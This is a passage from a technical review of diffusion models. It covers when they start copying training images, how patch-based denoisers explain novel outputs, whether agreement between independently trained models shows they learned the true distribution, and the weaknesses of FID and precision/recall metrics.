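Bonnaire and colleagues measured when this change occurs. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and counted a generated image as a copy if it was at least three times closer to one training photograph than to any other. With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. Copies appeared after roughly 300 steps per training image.

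With 1,000 training images, the network makes good new images between 100,000 and 300,000 training steps. With 32,768 images, this period lasts until almost 10 million steps. With about 330, it disappears, because copying begins as soon as the images are good. Wider networks started making good images and started copying sooner, by about the same proportion, so the number of training images at which the period disappears hardly changed.

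If the same rule held for a million images, copying would begin only after 300 million steps. The figure would differ for another network or optimiser. Favero and colleagues report that Adam, the optimiser most developers use, changes the number of steps by a constant factor but keeps it proportional to the number of images. They found the same proportionality in a text model with 165 million parameters and in Stable Diffusion after further training on a small set of captioned images.

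Favero and colleagues explain the delay with a simplified model, kernel regression, in which training corrects each component of the error at its own fixed speed. A component with speed λ takes a time of about 1/λ to learn. The broad features of the correct denoiser have speeds that don't depend on the number of training images, n. To copy, the network must also learn a narrow correction around each training image. Only a fraction 1/n of the training examples fall near any one image, so the speed of that correction is proportional to

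σ^ν / n

where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. The time needed is therefore proportional to n, and it is longest at low noise, where copying happens. Bonnaire and colleagues reached a similar result for a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. They also identified a threshold, which rises with the size of the network, above which there are too many images to memorise however long training lasts. Capacity and training time thus fit into one picture, in which early stopping matters below the threshold and capacity is enough above it.

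Studies disagree about whether the start of copying depends on the number of training steps or the number of passes through the data. Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger datasets delayed copying even when every step used every image, so the delay wasn't caused by the network seeing each image less often. Favero and colleagues likewise found that the number of steps mattered and the batch size did not. Marion and Wu, however, found that the number of steps before copying was inversely proportional to the batch size for batches of 16 to 128 images, which amounts to a fixed number of passes through the data. These last two findings can't both hold for all batch sizes, so a developer would do better to watch for a gap between the losses on training and held-out images than to rely on a formula.

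### Large learning rates

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can also keep a network from learning D. In the two-pixel example, D(y) rises from 0 to 1 around y = 0.5, with a maximum slope of 1/(4σ²). The slope is 0.25 at σ = 1, 25 at σ = 0.1 and 2,500 at σ = 0.01. To fit a function this steep, the network has to settle in a sharp minimum of the training loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot.

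Gradient descent can't settle in a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate. If the loss near the minimum is ½λθ², where θ is the distance of a weight from its best value, a step with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηλ)θ. When λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) uses this limit to prove that, at low noise, training cannot settle arbitrarily close to D if the learning rate is above a constant times σ².

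The proof covers one-dimensional data and two-layer networks. In an experiment with ten points in a plane, a learning rate of 0.05 led to samples close to the training points, while a rate of 2 did not. But with the larger rate, the network seemed to have learned little more than a Gaussian fitted to the ten points. Wu and colleagues say that their result does not guarantee better samples.

In *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) randomly moved the weights of trained networks away from their minimum, along paths that kept the loss low. The altered generators copied less without losing their ability to generalise.

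### Denoisers that see only a patch

Capacity and training explain why a network misses D, but not why the new images look sensible, since a network that misses D could produce noise. Kamb and Ganguli looked for an explanation in the structure of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. The output at a pixel therefore depends only on a patch of the image around it (locality), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (translation equivariance).

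They worked out the best denoiser under these two restrictions. It resembles D, but it compares patches instead of whole images:

new value of a pixel = Σₚ wₚ · (centre pixel of p)

The sum runs over all patches p at every position in the training images. The weight wₚ is proportional to exp(−‖q − p‖²/2σ²), where q is the noisy patch around the pixel. Distant pixels can therefore move towards different training images, forming a mosaic. When sampling ends, each pixel equals the centre pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

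In their simplest example, the training set has one black image and one white one, and the patches are three pixels by three. D can return only these two images, while the local denoiser can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its patch. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick meet this condition, for example. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with image size.

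The theory is unusually easy to test because it predicts individual images. Kamb and Ganguli gave a trained network and their formula the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. They adjusted only the patch size, which shrinks as sampling proceeds. The table shows the median r² for two convolutional designs, where r² is the share of the variation between pixels that the formula explains.

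| Images | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Faces | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The version of the theory that takes patches only from the same position best matched the U-Net's faces. This makes sense because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph, and a U-Net can use the image's borders to locate a pixel.

The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in sampling, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture develops into a leg without information about how many legs there are elsewhere. A simulator with this fault could draw convincing snow on every part of a street but leave tyre tracks that stop halfway along it.

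Many current image generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. On CIFAR-10, the local theory's r² for a U-Net with attention was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact denoiser D, which produces copies. Since even copies score 0.48, broad areas of light and dark probably contribute a good deal to r², and images could still differ greatly in content at 0.77. Where the theory predicted a mosaic, the network with attention often produced a recognisable object against a smoother background.

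The explanation only partly applies to models of discrete data, such as text. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar theory for models that replace symbols with random ones, but finds that locality and equivariance are not enough to explain models that mask symbols.

### How much a patch can reveal

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, July 2026) works out when such a restricted denoiser begins to copy. In this theory, the denoiser computes each pixel from a limited observation C of the noisy image, such as a patch. It uses Bayes' rule to find the probability that C came from each training image, then averages that pixel's value over the training images, weighted by these probabilities. If nearly all the probability falls on one training image, the pixel is a copy of that image's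 pixel.

Picking one image out of n takes log n units of information. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli proved that, in the limit of many images and large observations, the remaining uncertainty about the source is

log n − I(C; x) if this is positive, and otherwise 0

where I(C; x) is the mutual information between the observation and a clean image x from the real distribution. The denoiser therefore copies when the observation contains at least log n units of information and generalises when it contains less.

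A rough calculation shows how large a patch must be to identify the training image it came from. Picking out one of 50,000 images takes log 50,000, or 10.8, nats of information. If pixels were independent Gaussians with variance 1, each noisy pixel would provide ½ log(1 + 1/σ²) nats. At σ = 3, identification would take about 205 pixels, or a patch 14 pixels wide. The width falls to between 5 and 6 pixels at σ = 1, and to just over 2 at σ = 0.1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs resemble each other and so provide less information, so the true widths are larger.

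This explains why the patch has to shrink during sampling. Hunt and colleagues found that the best patch is about as large as it can be without causing copying. In one demonstration at σ = 1, a patch 7 pixels wide was best at removing noise from a new image. A 5-pixel patch gave poor results, and a 15-pixel patch restored a training image perfectly but failed on the new one.

Patches can be larger with more training data, but their width grows slowly. For a given amount of noise, the largest safe width grows with √(log n), where n is the number of training images, so squaring n makes the patch only about 1.4 times as wide. Learning relations between distant parts of a scene this way alone would therefore take a very large number of images.

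Ordinary photographs need less data than this suggests, because their structure is similar at different scales. Hunt and colleagues estimate that the log n needed to use correlations across an image without copying grows as the image's width to the power ε, which is typically 0.1 to 0.3. With ε = 0.2, making an image 32 times as wide doubles log n, so if 1,000 images were enough at a width of 32 pixels, a million would be enough at 1,024. But the estimate concerns correlations between pairs of pixels, which give little information about whether a car has the right number of wheels.

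Local denoisers of this type also predicted the output of networks with attention, including diffusion transformers, early in training. The r² peaked at around 0.9 after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined. The theory does not cover what a network learns after that point, and it leaves out the effects of training and most effects of architecture.

### Marion and Wu's experiments

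In May 2026, Marion and Wu compared the explanations with the results of one set of experiments. They trained U-Nets of 3 million to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, and varied the batch size and learning rate. The time before the models began copying grew in proportion to the number of images, as both Bonnaire et al. and Favero et al. had found.

Other findings were harder to explain simply by network capacity relative to the amount of data. With more training images, copying began later and the best results before it were more faithful. Larger networks began copying sooner, but their best results were also more faithful. Smaller batches and larger learning rates improved the best results too. The theory of sharp minima supports both choices, but it describes the solution reached at the end of training, whereas these improvements appeared earlier.

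Most surprisingly, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again during training, and it was nearly the same for training and held-out images. Classifiers show a similar pattern, called double descent, in their error on new data. Here the distance to the training images followed the pattern too, so ordinary overfitting can't explain it. For part of the training, the networks had a low loss but produced images that, as a collection, were far from the real distribution.

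Marion and Wu split the loss by noise level to look for the cause of this rise and fall, but found no meaningful pattern. The final fall may come partly from copying, since a varied set of copies resembles any other sample from P. Marion and Wu did not see the rise and fall in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may not affect large datasets. A team training on a few thousand images should still compare several saved versions of its generator, because the one with the lowest training loss may be among the worst.

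From this evidence, Marion and Wu argue that early stopping and the slow onset of copying largely explain why large diffusion models don't memorise. They want research to move on to what the networks learn before copying begins. This puts them at odds with three existing lines of work:

- Some theorists assume that the network has nearly learned the correct denoiser and calculate how its errors build up during sampling. Marion and Wu consider this problem well understood.
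- Others prove how fast G approaches P as the dataset grows, usually for a network that minimises the training loss and has limited capacity. Marion and Wu object that standard networks have enough capacity to copy.
- A third group continues to ask why copying doesn't happen, which Marion and Wu regard as "essentially solved".

Diffusion models probably don't copy their training sets wholesale, but less complete forms of memorisation remain. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that models often reproduce only part of their training set, and links this to how well the data cover the region around each image. A generator could therefore produce new sunny streets while copying its few blizzards, with little effect on the average rate of copying. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) finds that state-of-the-art models remove noise better from training images than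 from held-out ones, and that this gap grows during training. Their sampling paths also lean increasingly towards the training data, whether or not the final images are copies.

### What fills the gaps between training images

A diffusion model produces a new image only because its network failed to fit the training sample exactly, so what the image contains depends on how the network failed. In some simplified models, theorists can describe the result completely. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the generated distribution approaches a Gaussian when the network is very wide, its weights hardly move during training, and there are about as many training images as dimensions. At best, this distribution gets only the averages and the correlations between pairs of pixels right.

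A bias towards simple distributions could remove a rare condition without causing any copying. Suppose a road pixel has a brightness of 0.3 on bare road and 0.9 under snow, and snow covers it in 2% of scenes. A Gaussian with the same mean (0.312) and standard deviation (0.084) gives a brightness above 0.8 only about three times in a billion, so snow practically disappears. This example is only an illustration, because the theorem assumes data without such widely separated groups and practical networks learn much more than a Gaussian.

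Longer training doesn't correct this bias as one might hope. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues found that as the training loss approaches zero, their networks lose the correlations and treat everything outside the immediate surroundings of the training images as pure noise. The networks can reach this stage without producing copies, so overfitting and copying are separate failures.

Favero and colleagues studied partial learning with an artificial grammar, in which rules at several levels determine which strings of symbols are valid. The lowest rules apply to neighbouring symbols and the highest to the whole string. Learning the rules up to level ℓ takes about v · m^(ℓ+1) training strings, where v is the number of symbols and m is the number of ways to write each one. With v = 16 and m = 3, that is about 430 strings for level 2 and 11,700 for level 5.

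A network trained on 1,024 strings learned the lowest two levels before it began to copy. It never learned the highest two, and its strings became valid as a whole only once they were copies. With other settings, about 4,100 strings were enough to learn every rule, and a network trained on 16,384 produced new strings that were mostly valid throughout. Stopping training before copying begins therefore keeps the output new, but the network also needs enough data to learn the overall structure. In a small collection of snowy streets, a network might learn the texture of snow long before it learns where ploughs and traffic clear the road.

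Generators that start from a given image can also fail by producing new images with little variety. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) studies models in which each training image has its own condition, such as a version of itself reduced to 8 by 8 pixels. The model returned the matching training image when given a condition from the training set. Given a new condition, it produced new images that fitted the condition but were nearly identical to each other.

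A model of natural variation, G(x, δ), is in a similar position, because each street x usually appears only once in its training data. It might produce a convincing new image of an unfamiliar street in snow, yet add almost the same snow for every value of δ. Generating the same street with a hundred different values of δ would reveal this problem, which searching for copies or inspecting single images would miss.

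## If models trained on different data agree, have they learned the truth?

A network that doesn't copy its training images could still fill the gaps between them arbitrarily. One way to check is to train a second network on different images from the same source. If both networks fill the gaps similarly, their output can't depend much on which images each was trained on.

### Two networks with no faces in common

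Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tried this with photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels. They removed near-duplicates and drew pairs of sets with no image in common. Each set in a pair had 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 images. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each set, started both networks in a pair from the same random noise, and measured the cosine similarity of the two resulting images, which is 1 for a perfect match.

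When trained on up to 100 images, each network returned photographs from its own training set, so the two results showed different people. With 1,000, the results resembled training photographs but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly the same face, which resembled nothing in either training set. The results were similar for images of bedrooms and for a smaller network with 700,000 parameters.

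From some starting noise, however, the two networks' paths separated about halfway through sampling and ended at different faces. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 faces per network and then compared the directions in which the two networks moved a slightly noisy photograph. The directions were very similar at σ = 1, but at σ = 0.001 their cosine similarity was only 0.55. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had stopped sampling at σ = 0.05, so their images could not show this disagreement.

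### What agreement measures

For a diffusion model, learning P amounts to removing noise as well as possible. With f for the network and f* for the best possible denoiser for P, Kadkhodaie and colleagues show that

KL(P ‖ G) ≤ ∫ [error of f at noise σ − error of f* at noise σ] · σ⁻³ dσ

where the errors are expected squared errors on new images and the integral runs over all noise levels. The factor σ⁻³ gives extra weight to low noise, which is where the two networks agree least.

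The excess error consists of variance, which depends on the particular training sample, and bias, which comes from the design of the network and its training and would remain with any sample. Comparing two networks trained on different samples measures only the variance. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as near-zero variance and call this definition "agnostic to model bias". Nobody knows f* for photographs, so they relied on image quality as a sign of low bias, while noting that good quality doesn't guarantee it.

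*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) goes further and treats agreement between diffusion models as a by-product of learning the true distribution. One of its tests used a trained diffusion model as the source of the data, so the true distribution was known. A second model trained on that output reached a reproducibility score of 0.80 against the first. This is a favourable case, because a diffusion model can represent a distribution that a diffusion model produced, but it may not be able to represent the distribution of real street photographs.

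### Geometry-adaptive representations

To explain how 100,000 images could be enough, Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked at what their networks do to a single noisy image y. Their networks have no additive constants, so the output can be written as

f(y) = Σₖ λₖ · ⟨y, eₖ⟩ · eₖ

The network in effect splits the noisy image y into patterns eₖ, multiplies the amount of each pattern by a factor λₖ, and adds the results. Ideally, the factor is s²/(s² + σ²), where s is the amount of the pattern in the clean image and σ is the strength of the noise. This keeps 90% of a pattern that is three times as strong as the noise, but only 10% of a pattern that is a third as strong as the noise. The method works well if a few strong patterns make up most of the image.

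In the trained networks, the patterns were waves that ran along the contours of the face and across its smooth regions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. The basis depends on the image because the contours do, and it suits photographs, which consist largely of smooth regions separated by edges. A network that already favours such patterns has much less to learn from data.

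They checked this on artificial images for which theory gives the best possible result. On smooth regions with smooth boundaries, where harmonic patterns of this kind are optimal, the networks' error fell with the noise at nearly the optimal rate. The networks did worse on pictures of disks. Five numbers determine each picture (two for position, one for size and two for brightness), so at low noise an ideal denoiser needs only five patterns. The network found these five but also kept some unnecessary waves, which let some of the noise through. In a third test, they shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. An ideal denoiser could undo the shuffle, but the network did much worse than on ordinary faces.

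Both failures occurred with 100,000 training images. They are examples of bias, and a second network of the same design would probably make the same errors, so comparing the two networks would not reveal them.

The explanation may also apply only to convolutional networks. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found no such harmonic basis in diffusion transformers and linked their generalisation to attention that stays local.

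### A model with one dominant factor

Much of the agreement comes from the mean and covariance that the datasets share. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets and transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces. All of them gave similar images from the same noise, and so did a plain Gaussian model that used only the mean and covariance of the pixels. When Wang and colleagues instead split the data so that the halves had different means or variances, the networks agreed much less.

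A Gaussian model is therefore a reasonable place to study what agreement means. In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) solve one exactly. Each data point is a list of d numbers from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

I + β · uuᵀ

The variance is 1 in every direction except along the unit vector u, where it is 1 + β. Here u represents a factor that shifts many of the numbers together, and β is the strength of that factor. The generator estimates the covariance matrix from n samples, optionally adds a small constant σ² to every variance, and multiplies a random Gaussian vector z by the square root of the resulting matrix.

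Maillard and Goldt train two such generators on separate samples and define three overlaps, each between 0 and 1:

- Memorisation, m, is the cosine similarity between a generated vector and the closest training vector, averaged over z.
- Agreement, q, is the cosine similarity between the two generators' outputs for the same z, averaged over z.
- Recovery, Q, is the cosine similarity between the directions in which the two generators' outputs vary most.

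None of the three depends on sign. Memorisation is 1 for a single training sample and falls quickly as the number of samples, n, grows. When d is very large and σ = 0, it is roughly √(2 log n / n), or about 0.3 at n = 100.

### Why agreement is gradual and recovery is abrupt

With σ = 0, the formula for agreement is

q = (average of √λ)²

where the λ are the variances that the generator estimates along its d principal directions. Nearly all the true variances are 1, but chance spreads the estimates between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))² once n is at least d. Their average stays at 1, and spreading them lowers the average square root. As n grows past d the spread narrows steadily, so q rises smoothly towards 1. The factor affects only one of the d variances and has practically no influence on q.

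Recovery follows a different rule:

Q = 0 if n < d/β², and otherwise Q = (β²n/d − 1) / (β(1 + βn/d))

For d = 1,000 and β = 0.2, the threshold is 1,000/0.04 = 25,000 samples. The formulas give these values:

| Training samples | Agreement q | Recovery Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

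With 5,000 samples, the two generators give almost the same output for the same z, but their main directions are completely unrelated. The factor's true variance is 1.2, while chance alone produces directions with an estimated variance of up to 2.09. With 25,000 samples, that limit falls to 1.44. The factor's estimated variance, which includes chance fluctuations that line up with it, is also 1.44 at this point. With more samples, the factor stands out from chance, and both generators' main directions begin to lean towards u. Q starts to rise abruptly at this threshold, but then climbs gradually.

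A stronger factor reverses the order. With β = 4, recovery begins at about 63 samples, long before the generators agree.

The factor can still be present in the output when recovery is zero. With 5,000 samples, the estimated variance along u is typically within about 2% of the truth, so generated vectors vary along u about as much as real ones. But they vary even more in hundreds of other directions where the real data do not, so someone studying the generated data could not tell which direction mattered.

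### Which distance each overlap controls

Agreement controls the Kullback–Leibler divergence between G and P. If the same σ² is added to the variances of P, the divergence D per dimension satisfies

−½ log q ≤ D ≤ 2 · [1 + log(1 + 1/σ²)] · (1 − q)

D therefore approaches zero as q approaches 1. But the factor's strength does not affect this divergence to leading order, or the total variation distance when σ = 0. A change of coordinates can remove the factor from both P and G without altering either distance.

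Recovery is related to the maximum-sliced distance, which compares the two distributions after projecting them onto the line where they differ most. For these Gaussians, it is half the largest difference between their variances in any direction. Maillard and Goldt show that this distance falls in proportion to √(1 − Q) as Q approaches 1.

This second link holds only when β is at least 1 + √(d/n), so it never holds for a factor weaker than 1. In the worked case, chance variance in other directions determines the distance, which falls from 0.55 at 5,000 samples to 0.22 at 25,000 with no jump at the threshold. A factor weak enough for recovery to lag well behind agreement is therefore too weak for Q to control this distance. In this case, two generators can agree without having identified the factor, but missing it adds less to the distance than you would expect from the zeros in the table.

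### From the Gaussian model to photographs

In photographs, variance falls steadily from broad patterns of light and dark to fine detail, with no single dominant direction against an even background. Any two sets of face photographs therefore share the broadest patterns, so Q is high even with few samples.

Maillard and Goldt corrected for this with a rotated overlap, Q*. They used a Fourier transform to break each image into waves of different frequencies, rescaled every wave to the same variance, and looked for the main pattern in how the waves vary together. Q* measures how similar that pattern is in the two sets. As the number of images grows, Q* stays low and then rises sharply. When they randomised the position of every wave in every image, which destroys the shared pattern but keeps the strength of each wave, Q* stayed near zero while q and Q did not change.

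They then trained their own convolutional denoisers on separate sets of faces and analysed the images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. In both cases q rose gradually, Q was uninformative and Q* rose sharply. The distinction between agreement and recovery therefore also holds in real diffusion models.

The Gaussian model's numbers do not carry over to photographs. Maillard and Goldt measured sample size for photographs relative to the image's width, not its number of pixels, so a developer can't calculate how many photographs to collect by putting the pixel count into d/β². Memorisation also fades after a handful of samples in the Gaussian model, whereas the U-Nets could still copy a set of 100 faces.

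In the Gaussian model, the two generators' errors are independent, so their main directions can agree only if both point towards u. But two networks of the same design share their biases and could agree on a wrong pattern, so a high Q* on generated images is evidence that the pattern is stable but doesn't prove that it is true.

### How networks can agree and be wrong

Maillard and Goldt add a caveat that doesn't arise in their Gaussian model, because a Gaussian has only one cluster. If P has several clusters and two generators both miss the same ones, as in mode collapse, their outputs can match closely while both are far from P. Two generators of street scenes that never produce fog would still pass a test that only compares their outputs. The two training sets also usually come from one collection, so if that collection has no photographs taken at night, both generators will omit night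 scenes and their outputs will still match.

Limited data can also push both networks in the same direction. Wang and colleagues proved that a Gaussian denoiser trained on few samples behaves, on average, as if the noise were stronger than it is, so it suppresses weak patterns and pulls its output towards the average image. Their U-Nets showed the same effect. With 3,000 training images, the generated faces were no longer copies but had smoother textures and backgrounds than real ones. With 30,000, the effect had largely disappeared.

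Agreement between networks can even peak before they are closest to the truth. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 small images of faces. The networks' outputs were most similar early in training, then became less similar while their error on held-out images kept falling.

An experiment with an artificial grammar like the one Favero and colleagues used, but with a known ideal denoiser, showed why. Networks trained on different strings agreed while they were learning the short-range rules. They then began learning the longer-range rules from too few examples, so what each network learned depended on its own data. An imperfect version of these rules was still more accurate than none, so the networks moved closer to the truth while moving further from each other. The effect was clear with 12,000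 strings and negligible with 70,000. A developer who stopped training when agreement was greatest would get a generator that had learned only the coarser structure.

The test also applies mainly to diffusion models. Rotating the latent space of a GAN or VAE changes which image each vector gives but leaves G the same. Two equally good GANs can therefore give unrelated images for the same vector, as Wang and colleagues point out.

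### Lighting and other global factors

Maillard and Goldt give illumination and pose as examples of factors that affect a whole image. Many natural conditions also do this. For example, when the sun goes behind a cloud, almost every pixel changes a little, and the changes are related.

Overall brightness is probably easy to learn, since it accounts for much of the variance between photographs. Weaker global factors, such as a thin haze or the direction of the light, are a greater concern. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han et al., 2025) tested relations between features of a scene, such as the sun's height and a shadow's length. Diffusion models learned the coarse rules but struggled with precise ones, and even Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced shadows that did not match the lighting.

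The measurement is cleaner in cosmology, because a simulation's global factors are known exactly. Pan and Kern (2026), in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on simulated maps of hydrogen gas. They requested 64 maps for each of 32 universes that the models had not seen, and used a separate network to estimate the density of matter from each map. For each universe, they checked whether the middle 68% of the estimates included the requested density. When they used maps from real simulations instead, this range included the correct density for 27 of the 32 universes.

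With 1,024 training maps, the model no longer copied them, but the maps it generated lacked about a third of the variation at large scales. The density estimates were too low for dense universes, and their range included the requested density in only 15 cases. With 4,096 training maps, it did so in 25. Pan and Kern trained only one model for each training set size, so the exact numbers may change, but a team that stopped collecting data once the copying stopped would have had a simulator that produced maps with the wrong density of matter.

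## How can one test whether a generator is faithful?

Pan and Kern could check their generated maps against simulated universes whose matter density they knew. Developers who generate street photographs have no such reference and can only compare a collection of real images with a collection of generated ones. No single comparison detects every fault, so the right test depends on which fault worries them most.

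### Fréchet Inception Distance

The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The developer passes both collections through Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and records 2,048 numbers, called features, for each image. With μ for the average feature vector, Σ for the covariance matrix, and r and g for real and generated,

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

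Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If both sets of features were Gaussian, FID would be the smallest average squared distance that the generated features must move to match the real distribution. Salmè, Tronchin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Generative Learning Trilemma*, note that FID reflects both fidelity and diversity, so a poor score doesn't show which one is lacking.

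Real features are not Gaussian, and very different collections can have the same mean and covariance. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) adjusted the pixels of 512 noise images until their features nearly matched the mean and covariance of an ImageNet reference set. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for held-out photographs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariance of 2,048 features and Chen had fitted the noise to the reference set. Chen avoided the first problem in a larger test, using a two-cluster distribution with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features. With 25,000 samples, its FID was 2.00, compared with 1.99 for real data.

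Rare conditions have little effect on a mean or a covariance. Take the generator that shows snow in 0.5% of scenes instead of 2% and is otherwise perfect. If snow shifts an image's features by a fixed vector of length L, the FID with unlimited samples is at most

[0.015² + (√(0.02 × 0.98) − √(0.005 × 0.995))²] · L² ≈ 0.005 · L²

Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) found in *The Fault in Our Metrics* that the average distance from a real ImageNet photograph to the nearest of 10,000 others is about 10.6. If snow shifted the features that far, the missing snow would add at most 0.57 to the FID. By comparison, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* that the FID between ImageNet's validation and training photographs is 1.68.

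FID doesn't penalise copying either. Vashist and colleagues treated random ImageNet training photographs as if a generator had made them. A set of 10,000, less than 1% of the collection, had an FID of 4.13, and a set of 50,000 had an FID of 0.85. A generator that could only return those 50,000 photographs would therefore beat every generator they tested except four trained directly to reduce a Fréchet distance. Measuring FID against held-out photographs would hardly help, since Marion and Wu found that copies are about as far from held-out photographs as from the training set.

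### The choice of features

FID can reveal only differences that appear in the Inception features it compares. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) showed people one image at a time and asked whether it was real or generated. More than 1,000 participants gave 207,000 answers about images from 41 generators. On three of the four datasets, diffusion models fooled people most often, yet FID often ranked them below GANs. For photographs of faces, the features that most influenced FID came mainly from outside the face.

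Replacing Inception with the vision network DINOv2 largely removed the disagreement with human judges, but those judges assessed only realism. Stein and colleagues add that the DINOv2 version still emphasises fidelity more than diversity, and that it gave a strong score to a diffusion model whose settings had reduced the variety of its output.

FID may be particularly unreliable for weather. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that recognition networks learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness, and that versions of FID with newer features have the same weakness. A network that recognises a car equally well in haze and in sunshine may have features that barely change with haze, so a generator that never produces haze could still score well.

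In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) made the FID more informative by splitting it into contributions from different directions in feature space. They compared COCO photographs of everyday scenes with images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the photographs' captions. The FID was 14.6, and 24% of it came from a single direction that ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of one object, with the generated images closer to the simple end.

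The generated images had 56% of the real images' variance along the second direction, which loosely matched a mixture of brightness, weather, crowds and indoor or outdoor setting. This narrower range of conditions could be a serious fault in a learned simulator, but it accounted for only 3.8% of the FID.

The same decomposition explains an apparent failure of FID. Increasing the sampling steps from 15 to 50 improved the images' ImageReward, an automatic score of image quality, but worsened their FID. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from the direction of simpler composition. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) found that such reversals are more likely when the reference photographs are very varied. Here FID ranks the two step counts wrongly for choosing pictures to look at, but it may rank them correctly for making training data, because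 a detector has to work in cluttered scenes.

### Precision and recall

Precision measures fidelity, and recall measures coverage. In the usual version, the developer draws a ball around each real image's feature vector, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn in the same way around the generated images.

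Recall does not measure proportions, so Alaa and colleagues' caracal generator could score well on it. Recall is also averaged over all real images, so if 2% of real scenes have snow, a generator that never produces snow loses at most two percentage points.

Precision and recall scores mean little on their own. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) found in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* that the two metrics fail to detect when two distributions are identical. When Vashist and colleagues compared one set of real ImageNet photographs with another at k = 1, both scores were about 0.5. For one recent generator, raising k from 1 to 3 increased precision from 0.52 to 0.78 and recall from 0.44 to 0.70.

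The balls can also be so large that they include poor images. Vashist and colleagues encoded 5,000 photographs, added increasing noise to the codes and decoded them. The resulting images were visibly degraded, yet precision and recall stayed at 1.00 throughout. This test was unusually favourable to the degraded images because each one's original was in the reference set, so there was a ball centred close to it. A generator's poor images have no such originals unless the generator copies.

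Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of fidelity and diversity scores on artificial distributions for which the right answer was clear. The pairs included density and coverage, which Naeem and colleagues had proposed as replacements. Of the 14 checks on whether a score measures what it should, the best fidelity score passed 9 and the best diversity score passed 7. Every score failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. A simulator with correct roads, cars and buildings but the wrong density of haze could have this kind of fault. Räisä and colleagues conclude that these scores can help rank generators but cannot establish that a generator is good enough to use.

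Vashist and colleagues propose using distances directly instead of the balls. Their fidelity score is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one, and their coverage score is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one. The table gives some of their results on ImageNet. Lower is better in every column, and the last three columns use DINOv2 features.

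| Generator | FID | Fréchet distance | Generated to nearest real | Real to nearest generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 6.67 | 743 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 109 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| JiT-H | 1.65 | 80 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| JiT-H, further trained to lower FID | 0.39 | 124 | 61.7 | 54.5 |

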